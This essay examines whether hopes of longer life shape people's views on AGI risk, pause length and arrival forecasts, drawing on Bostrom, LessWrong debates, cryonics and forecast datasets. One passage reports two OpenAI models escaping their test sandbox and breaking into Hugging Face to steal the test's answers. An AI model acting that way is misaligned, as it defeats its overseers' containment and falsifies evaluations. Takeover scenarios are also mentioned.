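Several critics argued that superintelligence may not be the only route to a much longer life. In the simple model, people have 40 years left without it. If ordinary medicine or narrower AI had a 10 percent chance of giving them the same 1,400 years before they died, the limit would fall from 97 to 87 percent. If the chance were 50 percent, the limit would fall to 49 percent.

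In his more detailed models, Bostrom considers what would happen if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years. He says it might then make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years, because most people could expect to live that long anyway. Waiting 50 years would then be no worse for them than waiting less than 10 years is now.

Bostrom also calculates the best pause if death rates fell to those of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI existed, before anyone deployed it. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 80 percent, the best pause would grow from 2.2 years to 7.4. For people who discount the future by only 1.5 percent a year, it would be 22 years.

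One critic complained that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom answered that better brain preservation or better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that technical progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far. He hoped that AI short of full AGI might speed it up, and took this as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. He gave no probability, so readers can't tell whether the right limit is near 97 percent or near 50 percent.

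### People who do not exist yet

Habryka mainly complained that the choice of moral view determines the answer in advance. He compared the paper to advice for someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't mind killing others to do so. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

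Bostrom answered that philosophers often work out what one theory implies without endorsing it. He had done the same for the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* and other papers, and he thinks that view is even further from how governments make decisions. Another participant added that the person-affecting view counts everyone alive equally, so it isn't selfish. Some committed altruists hold it because they don't think creating new happy people helps anyone.

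That is a fair defence of the view, but Habryka also objected to how the paper is written. In one sentence of the conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without repeating that this holds only if future people don't count. He mentions the restriction in the title, the introduction and the opening of the conclusion, but someone who saw that sentence quoted alone could take it for general advice. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper this way, Bostrom called that plausible.

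The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom read Bostrom's paper as a call to speed up, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls its accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He was 58 when he wrote this, so he would gain more than most people from an early and successful launch, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

The timing formula also gives very different launch dates for the two moral views. On the impersonal view, new people replace those who die, so waiting is bad only because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1 percent a year. If the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is after 38 years, when the risk is about 1 percent. On the person-affecting view, with Bostrom's death rate, it is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19 percent. At today's global death rate,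 about 1.8 billion people would die between the two dates.

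## How people's motives relate to the AI risk they accept

If people acted on Bostrom's models, those who most wanted to live for centuries would be the most willing to accept the risk of building AGI early. Some people do want AGI soon for this reason, but others who want a very long life just as much are campaigning to ban AGI.

Katja Grace (2025), in *Winning the power to lose*, treated the two sides as natural allies, because almost everyone would gain from a good future and nobody wants to be dead. In her view, they disagree mainly about how dangerous AGI is. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who wants AI to advance faster, replied that his disagreements are often also about values, such as how bad it would be if our ageing parents died because delaying AI had delayed a cure. People who want longer lives can still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how much future people count,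 or what a delay would achieve.

### Andreessen and Yudkowsky

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen opposes any delay. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that slowing AI at all will cause deaths, and that preventing the AI that could have saved those lives is "a form of murder". He hopes for new cures, but the causes of death he lists are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, not old age.

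Eliezer Yudkowsky has opposed death from old age for more than 20 years. *Not Very Anti-Death* (2012) quotes a passage he wrote after his brother died, in which he wondered at atheists who could "accept so terrible a darkness without any hope". In 2007 he asked readers whether they would pull a six-year-old girl off a railway line, and whether they would save a 95-year-old dying of old age. He saw no age at which saving a life stops being good, so he thought a million-year life would also be good, if it were possible.

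Yudkowsky wants a treaty that shuts AI down, although Andreessen's policy might seem to suit him better than it suits Andreessen. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky says he will count his book with Nate Soares as a success only if it helps bring about such a treaty. On the book's website, in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, he and Soares call for strict enforcement and cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents.

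The two men disagree mainly about the probability of catastrophe. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, Yudkowsky told a reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5 percent chance AI would kill the reporter. Building AGI would not be worth that risk even under Bostrom's simplest model, which counts only living people, because a 0.5 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 7 years of life. Yudkowsky could therefore want the ban solely to save the lives of people alive today.

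Andreessen puts the risk near zero. In an earlier essay for his firm, a16z, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code and will no more come alive than a toaster. If he is right, delaying AI would lead to deaths without preventing a catastrophe. He seems to care about future people no less than Yudkowsky does, since he wants the population to grow to 50 billion or more and to settle other planets. If he came to believe in even a 1 percent risk of extinction, that goal would give him a strong reason to slow down.

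His argument is weak on this point, because a machine need not be alive to do something its makers didn't want. An example far less serious than killing everyone occurred in July 2026, when two OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability escaped their sealed environment and broke into the website Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

Andreessen also questions his opponents' motives, calling people who earn a living by worrying about AI "bootleggers", after the smugglers who profited when the United States banned alcohol. His own firm invests in AI companies, so the same reasoning would be grounds for distrusting him. A financial interest on either side is a reason to check that side's arguments, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

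Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, attributes Yudkowsky's views to "a very human obsession with death" that Yudkowsky has confused with fear of a godlike machine. This explanation is hard to accept because, as Watkins also notes, Yudkowsky has changed his mind dramatically since the early 2000s. When he founded his research institute in 2000, he wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible. He still hates death as he did then, but he has since become convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone. The obsession may explain why he has spent his life on the subject, but it can't explain why he turned against building superintelligence.

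### Barnett and his critics

Barnett estimates a 4 percent chance that AI will directly cause human extinction within 30 years. That risk is high enough to worry most people, but he still wants AI development to go faster.

This is partly because Barnett judges policies mainly by their effect on people alive now or soon to be born, and doesn't much mind whether humans or AIs live in the distant future. He argues that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave an empty planet, whereas an AI that replaced humanity might build its own civilisation, with minds whose lives also matter. The usual case for delay treats the loss of all future generations as an almost unlimited harm. Barnett thinks this relies on an unstated assumption that those generations must be human.

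Critics answered that Barnett had no evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth anything. They said it might contain no conscious beings, or its AIs might pursue only goals that humans would find pointless. He replied that it might equally be better than ours, and that nobody knows enough to assume either. But if its value is so uncertain, a cautious person would want to find out before letting it replace ours, because nobody could reverse the change.

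Barnett also argues that human values will change beyond recognition regardless, as they always have, so making AI safe would only postpone a future we would dislike. One reader compared this to telling a ten-year-old girl that she need not jump out of the way of a car because she will be a different person in 20 years. Barnett answered that the person in the example should be 90. That change makes sense only if humanity is already close to the end of anything we would value, and he gives little reason to think so.

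Logan Riggs, another LessWrong user, says he has values similar to Barnett's but leans towards caution. Riggs reasons that about 1 percent of the world's people die each year, so a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. He puts that risk at about 10 percent, high enough that a delay could lower it by more than one point.

The most important factor may be how much a delay would reduce the risk. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that a two-year pause, timed for when AI can do most safety research itself, would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a half or a third. If Barnett's estimate of 4 percent fell by half, the pause would save 2 percent of living people on average. If it fell by a third, the pause would save 1.3 percent. About 1.5 percent would die during the two years. A pause that effective would therefore roughly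 break even, even on Barnett's estimate and with no value placed on future people.

Barnett doesn't believe a pause would be that effective. He thinks researchers learn to make AI safe by releasing it and seeing what goes wrong, and that a pause would interrupt this process. Greenblatt answers that people could keep using existing systems in new ways while companies stopped making them more capable. Neither can cite an actual pause as evidence. Barnett concluded that he and Greenblatt disagreed mainly about the facts, which is closer to Grace's view of the dispute than to Barnett's original view.

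Some critics suspect that Barnett's interests shaped his beliefs. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit described a Mechanize essay as what happens when clever people do harmful things and their minds find reasons to see themselves as heroes. One reader objected that the founders had held similar views well before they started the company. Kulveit then pointed to a comment from two years earlier in which Barnett described AI gradually taking over from humans and called this very bad. Barnett said he had chosen his words poorly and had meant a violent takeover. He had written the same year that a peaceful one would be good. His company can't have created views he already held, but it gives him a reason to keep them.

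### A plan to finish AGI just in time

In late 2023 a LessWrong user openly made the selfish version of the argument. The user wanted to balance caution and recklessness so that AGI would arrive as late as possible while the user and the people closest to them were still alive. Every year until then would go to making AGI safer.

The user had never seen anyone else defend this position and suspected that many people held it in secret. Most people care far more about their own families than about strangers a thousand years away, so the plan fits how they already live. But admitting to it looks bad, and when the user raised it at meetups, people reacted with suspicion or hostility. If the view is common but hidden, it might explain some of the quarrel between people who want to pause AI and people who want to speed it up. The user saw a problem with this idea, because the loudest advocates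 of speed mostly post under false names and so have little reason to hide their motives.

The plan leads to a conflict between old and young. Everyone who accepts it wants AGI just before their own death, so an 80-year-old wants it within a few years and a 20-year-old can wait for decades. Any date they agreed on would determine who dies before AGI arrives. The user saw little room for a bargain, because nobody can compensate people who will be dead. The user also thought that people who expected to die before the agreed date might try to build AGI themselves, though they would probably lack the resources.

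Polls of the public don't yet clearly show this conflict. Many old people have grandchildren, and one LessWrong reader argued that most of them care more about their grandchildren's survival than their own. Few old people probably expect AGI to save them, either, but the conflict could become real if they started to.

The post drew 89 comments. One reader said that most decent people would give their own lives to stop their civilisation going extinct. Another compared the plan's morality to a cartoon villain's. A third agreed with it as strongly as possible, and said they had no interest in a glorious future without themselves and the people they loved.

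Not all the readers who accepted the selfish aim wanted to build AGI quickly. One agreed completely but supported a pause because they were young and confident that an early AGI would kill everyone. A doctor in India, with a 95-year-old grandfather and a mother who had liver disease, estimated about a 70 percent chance of reaching longevity escape velocity within 20 years without AGI. The doctor's estimate of the danger from AGI had fallen from 70 percent to 30, but even 30 seemed too much to risk when ordinary medicine might be enough. The longevity estimate is extremely optimistic for a field that has not yet slowed ageing in anyone. With a more typical estimate, the doctor might have decided that AGI was worth the risk.

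The post linked to an anonymous poll, but its author does not appear to have published the results. A later LessWrong vote, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, drew about 30 people. They gave the most support to pausing AI now if the whole world did so, and strongly opposed never building AGI. The organiser concluded that critics were wrong to say that people on the forum want to speed AI up in order to live forever. The vote is evidence against a wish to speed AI up, at least among these volunteers, but it does not show whether they want to live forever, as some supporters of a pause plainly do.

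### What a purely selfish person should do

A reader of the 2023 post tested the plan with a simple model. A person can die before AGI arrives, die because of it, or survive it, and the three chances add up to 100 percent. Every choice moves some probability from one outcome to another:

| Choice | Dying before AGI | Dying from AGI | Surviving AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on AI safety | no change | less likely | more likely |
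| Living healthily | less likely | slightly more likely | more likely |
| Delaying AGI | more likely | less likely | depends on age |
| Speeding AGI up | less likely | more likely | depends on age |

One reader concluded that safety work and healthy living are better than accelerating AGI even for the vast majority of purely selfish people. The reader estimated that someone in their twenties or thirties had only about a 10 percent chance of dying before AGI. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, it could remove at most that 10 percent risk, while exposing the person to a system that nobody had finished making safe. Another reader thought the estimate was overconfident because AGI might take much longer to arrive.

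In the model, people who care only about themselves gain a few thousand times as much from healthy habits as from a career in AI safety. This comparison uses the reader's guesses that good habits might add one percentage point to a person's chance of surviving until AGI, while one person's safety career might lower the risk of catastrophe by a few millionths. Selfish people also have little reason to spend a career speeding up AGI, because one person can hardly change when it arrives. Safety work is worthwhile for people who care about others, because lowering the risk by one millionth saves about 8,000 living people on average.

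The choice between speed and delay matters to a selfish person who is voting on a policy or running a large company. Suppose that waiting ten years would lower the risk from AGI to 5 percent, and that a person cares only about living to see a successful AGI. A man with a 45 percent chance of dying during the wait has a 55 percent chance of living until AGI arrives and then a 95 percent chance of surviving it, or 52 percent overall. He should prefer to launch today if today's risk is below 48 percent. The chances of death in the table are rough estimates from US life tables.

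| American man aged | Chance of dying within ten years | Highest risk today at which he should not wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2% | 7% |
| 55 | 11% | 15% |
| 75 | 45% | 48% |

A 75-year-old can want to launch AGI at a risk that a 30-year-old would find unacceptable, even if both have the same motive, believe the same forecasts and are equally selfish.

The length of the wait matters as much as age. *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* gives the example of a 55-year-old who can have AGI today at a 50 percent risk or in 70 years at a 1 percent risk. Taking the 50 percent risk may make selfish sense, because the 55-year-old would almost certainly be dead in 70 years. But if the safer AGI were only ten years away, the same person would have an 88 percent chance of living to see it and surviving it, so choosing AGI today would be much worse than waiting.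 The example makes selfish people look reckless because the wait it offers is longer than they could expect to live.

A commenter there argued that people divide mainly over whether they give great weight to the far future, and that selfishness has little to do with it. Barnett's case supports this, since he wants AGI built quickly for the sake of billions of strangers. Still, the two divides overlap, because a selfish person and a person who cares about everyone now alive both leave out people not yet born. The risk a selfish person will accept also depends on their age.

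### Brain preservation as a way to wait

Brain preservation would be a fallback for people who die before AGI, so they would lose less if AGI were delayed. When people on Twitter told Yudkowsky that AGI was their only chance of living forever, he asked why they had not signed up for cryonics.

A person's neurons can fall silent under deep anaesthesia or extreme cold, and the person can still wake up with their memories. Long-term memories seem to be stored mainly in the pattern of connections between neurons, which lasts for a while after the heart stops. Brain preservation would fix that pattern in place.

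One researcher, who favours brain preservation as an alternative to racing for AGI, worked with colleagues to survey neuroscientists and doctors. The neuroscientists gave a median estimate of 40 percent for the chance that a well-preserved brain would keep its long-term memories. Doctors typically gave a 25 percent chance that a patient preserved this way could ever be revived.

If the doctors' figure is right, preservation removes a quarter of the loss from dying early. The highest risk the 75-year-old in the table should accept to launch today then falls from 48 percent to 37. For the 30-year-old, it falls only from 7 percent to a little over 6. Preservation makes the most difference to the people with the strongest selfish reason to hurry, but at these odds they would still accept a large risk.

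The real odds are probably worse than 25 percent, because the doctors were judging a procedure done well, and many people die suddenly or far from anyone who could perform it. The Indian doctor could not persuade their grandfather to sign up or find a service in India that would preserve him. A hostile AGI would also kill the people in storage, and a friendly one might see no reason to revive them. But researchers hope to read a memory out of a preserved brain within about five years, and success would answer one of the main doubts.

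Barnett rejects cryonic preservation as a substitute for building AGI quickly, because he cares about nearly everyone on Earth and cannot persuade them all to sign up, and because people would still have to grow old, fall ill and die before being preserved. Greenblatt, who is much more cautious, also thinks cryonics changes the overall balance very little, though a very cheap version might save lives at a twentieth of today's cost.

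Several people have used cryonics to test the sincerity of those who want AGI built quickly to extend life. They argue that anyone desperate to live should at least have signed up for cryonics as a precaution, and few of these advocates seem to have done so. The test is unfair to people who think cryonics won't work or who mainly want to save others. It is fairer to those who expect superintelligence to have almost unlimited power over biology but are sure it could never repair a frozen brain.

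The researcher who ran the surveys thinks the heads of the AI companies could use the fact that people die every day as an argument against slowing down, even if fear of death doesn't drive them. It is a much better public reason than wanting to control the most powerful technology ever built. Cheap and reliable preservation would weaken the argument no matter who made it.

### How much risk people say they would accept

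A few people have put a number on the risk they would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said his "Faust parameter" might be as high as 2 percent. He used the term for the highest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

Aaronson's reason for accepting a 2 percent risk of extinction is curiosity, which shows that curiosity alone can justify a large risk. That risk equals, on average, about 160 million deaths among people now alive, more than two and a half times the number who now die in a year. But humanity could learn the answers in 2200 as well as in 2050, so curiosity is a reason to hurry only for someone who wants to be alive to learn them.

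The discussion under Grace's post produced several rates for a year's delay:

| Person | Existential risk worth accepting to get AGI a year sooner |
|---|---|
| Riggs | 1%, if only living people count |
| Barnett | closer to 1% than to 0.1%, as a guess at the common-sense view |
| Greenblatt | 0.1%, or 0.002% if deaths are the only cost of delay |
| Oliver Habryka | 0.01%, as a guess at what society would accept |

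If only the number of living people mattered, it would be worth accepting up to about a 0.75 percent added risk of everyone dying to get AGI a year sooner, because about that share of people die each year. Greenblatt would accept at most 0.1 percent. At that limit, getting AGI a year sooner would kill about 8 million people in expectation and might save 62 million.

Even his 0.1 percent limit rests mostly on his fear that a war, a pandemic or some other upheaval during the delay would leave AGI to less careful people. When he considers only the people who would die while waiting for AGI, his limit falls to 0.002 percent. So two people could both accept 0.1 percent, one to save the old and the other mainly to avoid a worse future for everybody.

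Barnett defends his higher rate by citing people's behaviour. Societies spend enormous sums on health care and very little on preventing extinction, leave debts to their descendants, and have fewer and fewer children. Greenblatt replies that societies also spend very little on ageing research. Barnett responds that campaigns against smoking and obesity slow some of the damage of ageing, even though they aren't called anti-ageing measures, and Greenblatt partly agrees. But spending is a poor guide to the risk people would accept, because they also neglect dangers they have never thought about. Habryka would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1 percent chance of extinction to get AGI a year early.

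These numbers also leave out who makes the choice. One reader imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with a drug that had a 10 percent chance of killing her and a 50 percent chance of letting her live to 200. If she would otherwise reach 80, the injection raises her life expectancy to 132 years, but her mother would be furious. The question reminded another reader of early inoculation, which gave people a usually mild case of smallpox to protect them from a worse one. Parents who chose that for their children took a real risk for a good reason, but a company that launches AGI makes the choice for every child in the world, including those whose parents would refuse.

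### People with a reason to hurry who still want caution

In 2023 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote *The Costs of Caution* after a man on Twitter asked supporters of an AI moratorium to think of terminally ill people who could not wait until Christmas. She took the objection seriously. Tens of thousands of scientists now work on the main causes of death, and she thought AGI could supply hundreds of millions more, all better than the best humans. So she argued that someone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should think there was a good chance of one within years of AGI.

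At 15, Piper hoped that research on ageing would let her grandparents live to see their great-great-grandchildren marry. By 2023 her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought that hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still wanted to slow its development because she feared a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.

A reader replied that he had thought about the question while his wife was dying. He still believed the risks were too great, even if people like her would not benefit. "Cost-benefit analysis is often very sad like that," he wrote.

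The sincerity of Piper and the widower is unusually easy to believe, because the policy they supported went against the interests of people they loved. Someone who suspects Andreessen of arguing for his investments, or safety researchers of arguing for their salaries, would find it hard to explain these two people's views by self-interest. But their sincerity doesn't make their estimate of the risk correct, since people can also make painful sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

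Other readers tried to avoid the sacrifice. One proposed slowing only the general systems that might become dangerous and letting medical AI continue at full speed. Another objected that an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language would threaten civilisation. Medical AI is not always safe, but a pause could treat a programme that helps radiologists read scans differently from one that designs viruses.

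### What a few outspoken people can show

Some people badly want longer lives but don't want AGI quickly, including Yudkowsky, Piper and several readers of the 2023 post. Yudkowsky's case is especially useful because he reversed his policy while keeping the same motive. A comparison of two different people can't rule out that they differ in temperament, income or friends.

A few individuals can't show how often the motive leads to haste. If 60 percent of people who long for a much longer life wanted AGI fast, compared with 40 percent of everyone else, the motive would matter a great deal, but it would still be easy to find dozens of people like Piper. The surveys of AGI projects found only a weak link between stated goals and safety work, but they barely covered life extension. People who write long forum posts about their reasons are also unusual, and they don't include those who quietly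 hope for a cure and never think about extinction.

Motives can also matter when people disagree about probabilities, because a motive can influence someone's estimate. The reader who agreed so strongly with the just-in-time plan admitted that it was hard to think straight while holding those values, because a safety plan that seemed likely to work would be such welcome news. If that reader had been a little less willing to look for flaws, some of the plans would have seemed fine at first. A person in that position could sincerely report a low risk, and an interviewer would attribute the disagreement to facts rather than motives.

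Researchers could test whether the wish for life extension affects people's estimates of AI risk by asking the same people for their estimates over many years. If the estimates tended to fall after a parent became seriously ill, when nothing about AI had changed, the wish would probably be affecting them.

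## Whether hope of living to see AGI shortens forecasts

Wanting to live longer could affect when people expect AGI as well as how dangerous they think it is. A 60-year-old who hopes AGI will stop them ageing needs it within about 20 years, and might find arguments that AGI will arrive in 2045 more convincing than arguments for 2080.

### Pattie Maes's plot

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues wanted to copy their minds into computers and expected to be able to do so soon. She found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted such copying, and plotted their predicted dates against the years in which they would turn seventy. She gave a talk on this, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", in 1993 at Ars Electronica, a technology and art festival in Linz, Austria. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who attended, recalled that each person's predicted date matched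 the year they would turn seventy, in a book passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013).

The story is hard to check. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody knows how many people she included or how close the matches were. Brooks published his account about ten years after the talk. The online contents list in Ars Electronica's *Festival-Program 1993* (1993) includes only one piece by Maes, "Building Artificial Creatures", though the catalogue could easily have omitted a talk.

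Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, repeated the exercise with a researcher's help in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He collected all the predictions of the singularity he could find, along with the predictors' birth dates. In about half the cases, the singularity was due before the predictor's death, assuming that everyone lived to 100. That generous assumption makes the result much less striking than Maes's.

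Kelly named his hypothesis after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope about other technologies. The Maes–Garreau point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while its author is still alive. Under the Maes–Garreau law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point. Kelly admitted he had not checked many other technologies. He suggested that people place their predictions within their lifetimes not only because they fear death but also because they find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone.

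### What the law implies at 30 and at 60

In Maes's plot, the predicted dates clustered around the end of each person's life, which is the strict version of the law. Kelly's wording, the weak version, requires only that the date fall within the person's life. The table shows what each version implies for people who expect to live to 80, alongside a habit of always saying "20 years".

| | 30-year-old's forecast | 60-year-old's forecast |
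|---|---|---|
| Strict version | about 50 years away | about 20 years away |
| Weak version | anything up to 50 years away | anything up to 20 years away |
| Habit of saying "20 years" | 20 years away | 20 years away |

A forecast of "20 years" from a 60-year-old fits all three rows, so it is not evidence of why they made it. The same forecast from a 30-year-old is evidence against the strict version. If most of the people in Maes's plot were about 50, a habit of saying "20 years" would have put their dates near their seventieth birthdays even if none of them hoped for immortality.

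Ray Kurzweil fits the strict version well. He has long predicted that by 2029, when he will be 81, a computer will pass the Turing test by conversing so well that people take it for a human. But he bases the date on trends in computing, and a single match between age and forecast could be a coincidence.

### Tests on a larger set of forecasts

The Singularity Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, paid two researchers to search the literature for AI predictions made since 1950. They found 257, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range.

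Kaj Sotala then compared the predicted dates with the predictors' lifespans. He assumed that people would live to 80 and kept only each person's first prediction, which left 37 people whose ages he could use. Armstrong (2012) reported in *AI timeline predictions* that only 6 of them, or 16 percent, had named a date within five years of their expected death. The paper used 55 predictions, of which 12, or 22 percent, fell within that range. Some people predicted AI four decades before their expected death, and others more than half a century after it.

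Sotala posted all 37 gaps between the predicted date and the expected death, so readers can try other cut-offs. Fourteen of these predictions fall within ten years of the expected death, about twice as many as if they were spread evenly over the century that contains nearly all of them. This may give the strict version some support, but the clustering could also arise because more than a third of the 95 predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, and a person in their late fifties who says "20 years" is naming a date when they would be close to 80. Armstrong noticed that people of about 50 might be slightly more likely to place AI just within their lifetimes, but he thought the effect was very weak.

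Age can help distinguish the two explanations. If people set the date by their own death, younger people should forecast a longer wait for AI, whereas people who habitually say "20 years" should do so at any age. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, removed duplicates and other doubtful entries from the data and added some predictions, leaving 65. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the correlation between a person's age and the number of years until they expected AI is −0.017.

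A correlation of −1 would mean that each extra year of age shortened the forecast by a fixed amount, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. The strict version would give −1 if everyone named the exact year of their death. Real forecasts would be less exact. If forecasters' ages typically differed from the average by 12 years, and their dates typically missed their own deaths by 20, the correlation would be about −0.5 (−12/√(12² + 20²)). With 65 predictions, chance could easily move the result by 0.25 in either direction, but it would rarely turn −0.5 into almost zero. A few predictions of a century or more could still hide a relationship among the rest.

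The weak version is much harder to rule out. Suppose everyone would otherwise forecast AI in 30 years, but people who would be dead by then shorten their forecasts to fit within their lifetimes. The 30-year-olds and 45-year-olds still say 30 years, and only the 60-year-olds say 20. Since the actual forecasts are spread over more than a century, a ten-year change among the oldest group would barely affect the correlation.

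Counting how many predicted dates fall within people's lifetimes doesn't settle the matter either, because the count depends on the lifespan assumed. Of Sotala's 37 people, 18 expected AI within their lifetimes if they lived to 80, and about 27 if they lived to 100, as Kelly assumed. Most young people would also satisfy the weak version without wishful thinking, because they have so many years left. A reader of Armstrong's post proposed a better comparison, pairing the predictions with the ages at random and counting how many fell within a lifetime. Someone replied that the real data looked roughly like that, but gave no figures.

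These predictions may also be the wrong ones for testing Maes's idea. She plotted forecasts of mind copying, which would save the forecaster's life directly, whereas human-level AI might not. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law could therefore hold for copying and the singularity but fail for human-level AI. Someone who expected AGI in 2040 and a cure for ageing in 2060 would have more reason to predict too early a date for the cure than for AGI.

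### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts make the same forecasts, came from a mistake. It had suggested that expertise was useless for these forecasts. AI Impacts points out in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the public data have no column showing who was an expert. A column labelled "expert authority" recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction, with alternatives such as "causal model" and "outside view". It marked 62 predictions, exactly the number that Armstrong and Sotala attribute to experts in their paper. Sotala thought this column must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and Armstrong agreed that the finding was an error.

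Because of the mix-up, Kurzweil, Brooks and Hans Moravec counted as experts when they relied on their own judgement and as non-experts when they gave a model or an argument. Even Ben Goertzel counted as a non-expert. The mistake does not affect the test of the Maes–Garreau law, which did not use this column.

AI Impacts regrouped the forecasters by occupation. Armstrong recalculated how far in the future each group predicted AI would arrive, and AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median dates.

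| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it after more than 75 years | Median date in forecasts made since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The last column is based on small groups, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and only 6 people in each of the remaining groups. Still, the AGI researchers' forecasts were much like those of futurists, and they typically expected AGI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. Hope of living to see AGI could explain this, since the early AGI community included people such as Bruce Klein who wanted AGI in order to live longer, but several other things could explain it too.

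### Selection as a rival explanation

Suppose 100 AI researchers make honest guesses, and half of them expect AGI in 20 years and half in 60. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so 20 of the 50 who expect it in 20 years do so, but only 5 of the other 50. Then 80 percent of the AGI researchers expect it in 20 years, compared with 40 percent of the others. The two groups' forecasts differ sharply even though nobody's hopes affected their guess.

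Hope of living to see AGI can also be correlated with early forecasts because of who chooses to work on AGI. Someone who wants AGI in order to live longer, but expects it in 2100, would do better to study the biology of ageing. The people with this motive who stay in AGI research are those who expect it soon enough to benefit. A survey of AGI researchers might therefore find that those who most want long lives have the shortest forecasts, even if that wish had not changed anyone's forecast.

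In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) found it hard to imagine that selection explained none of the gap between AGI researchers' forecasts and those of other AI researchers. She added two other possible causes: people often underestimate how long their own projects will take, and AGI researchers may know more about how close AGI is. She considered using the spread of forecasts to tell the explanations apart, but concluded that all three would produce similar graphs.

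A second kind of selection affects who speaks in public. Someone who thinks AGI is 15 years away may be more likely to announce it than someone who thinks it is 80 years away, because the nearer date is more exciting. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were about a decade later. Among AI researchers, the median was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in one survey, but among AGI researchers the median in the same survey was 2031, two years earlier than in their public statements.

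Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 enthusiasts at the 2009 AGI conference, 17 of whom were doing AI research, for *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). The median respondent gave AI a 10 percent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. When respondents asked about the test, the surveyors encouraged them to imagine a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one through trickery.

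After the 2011 conference, Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed two questions to the participants. Sixty of the more than 200 registrants replied. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and about 85 percent thought it would be good for humanity. Wishful thinking would produce a group that mostly welcomes AGI and expects it soon, but so would the choice of whom to survey, since people who think AGI is harmful or a century away have little reason to register for a conference about building it. Comparing the dates given by optimists and pessimists would be more informative, but Mills gives only the totals for each question, and with about nine pessimists the comparison would have been very rough.

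In 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues ran a much larger survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals, rather than people who had chosen to attend a conference on AGI. They collected forecasts from 2,778 people and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Taken together, the forecasts gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the corresponding date had been 2060. Being a year closer to death can't explain a 13-year shift, so most of the change must have had another cause. ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys.

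Early dates also aren't necessarily wrong. Chatbots can now hold a normal conversation for an hour, so the 2009 conference's median date of 2040 looks too late, if anything. This strengthens Grace's suggestion that AGI researchers knew something others didn't. But the enthusiasts of the 1960s were just as confident, and their dates passed without AGI.

### Why forecasts became shorter in November 2026

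In November 2026, two well-known forecasts moved sharply earlier, and both forecasters gave reasons that others can at least partly check. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had just estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. The AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and may destroy humanity. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the version of their model with the fastest progress, the chance of a speed-up that large by then had been less than 4 percent.

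The update's authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such AI a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

Hope is a poor explanation for this change, because the forecasters dread what they predict. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry" about the new forecast (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

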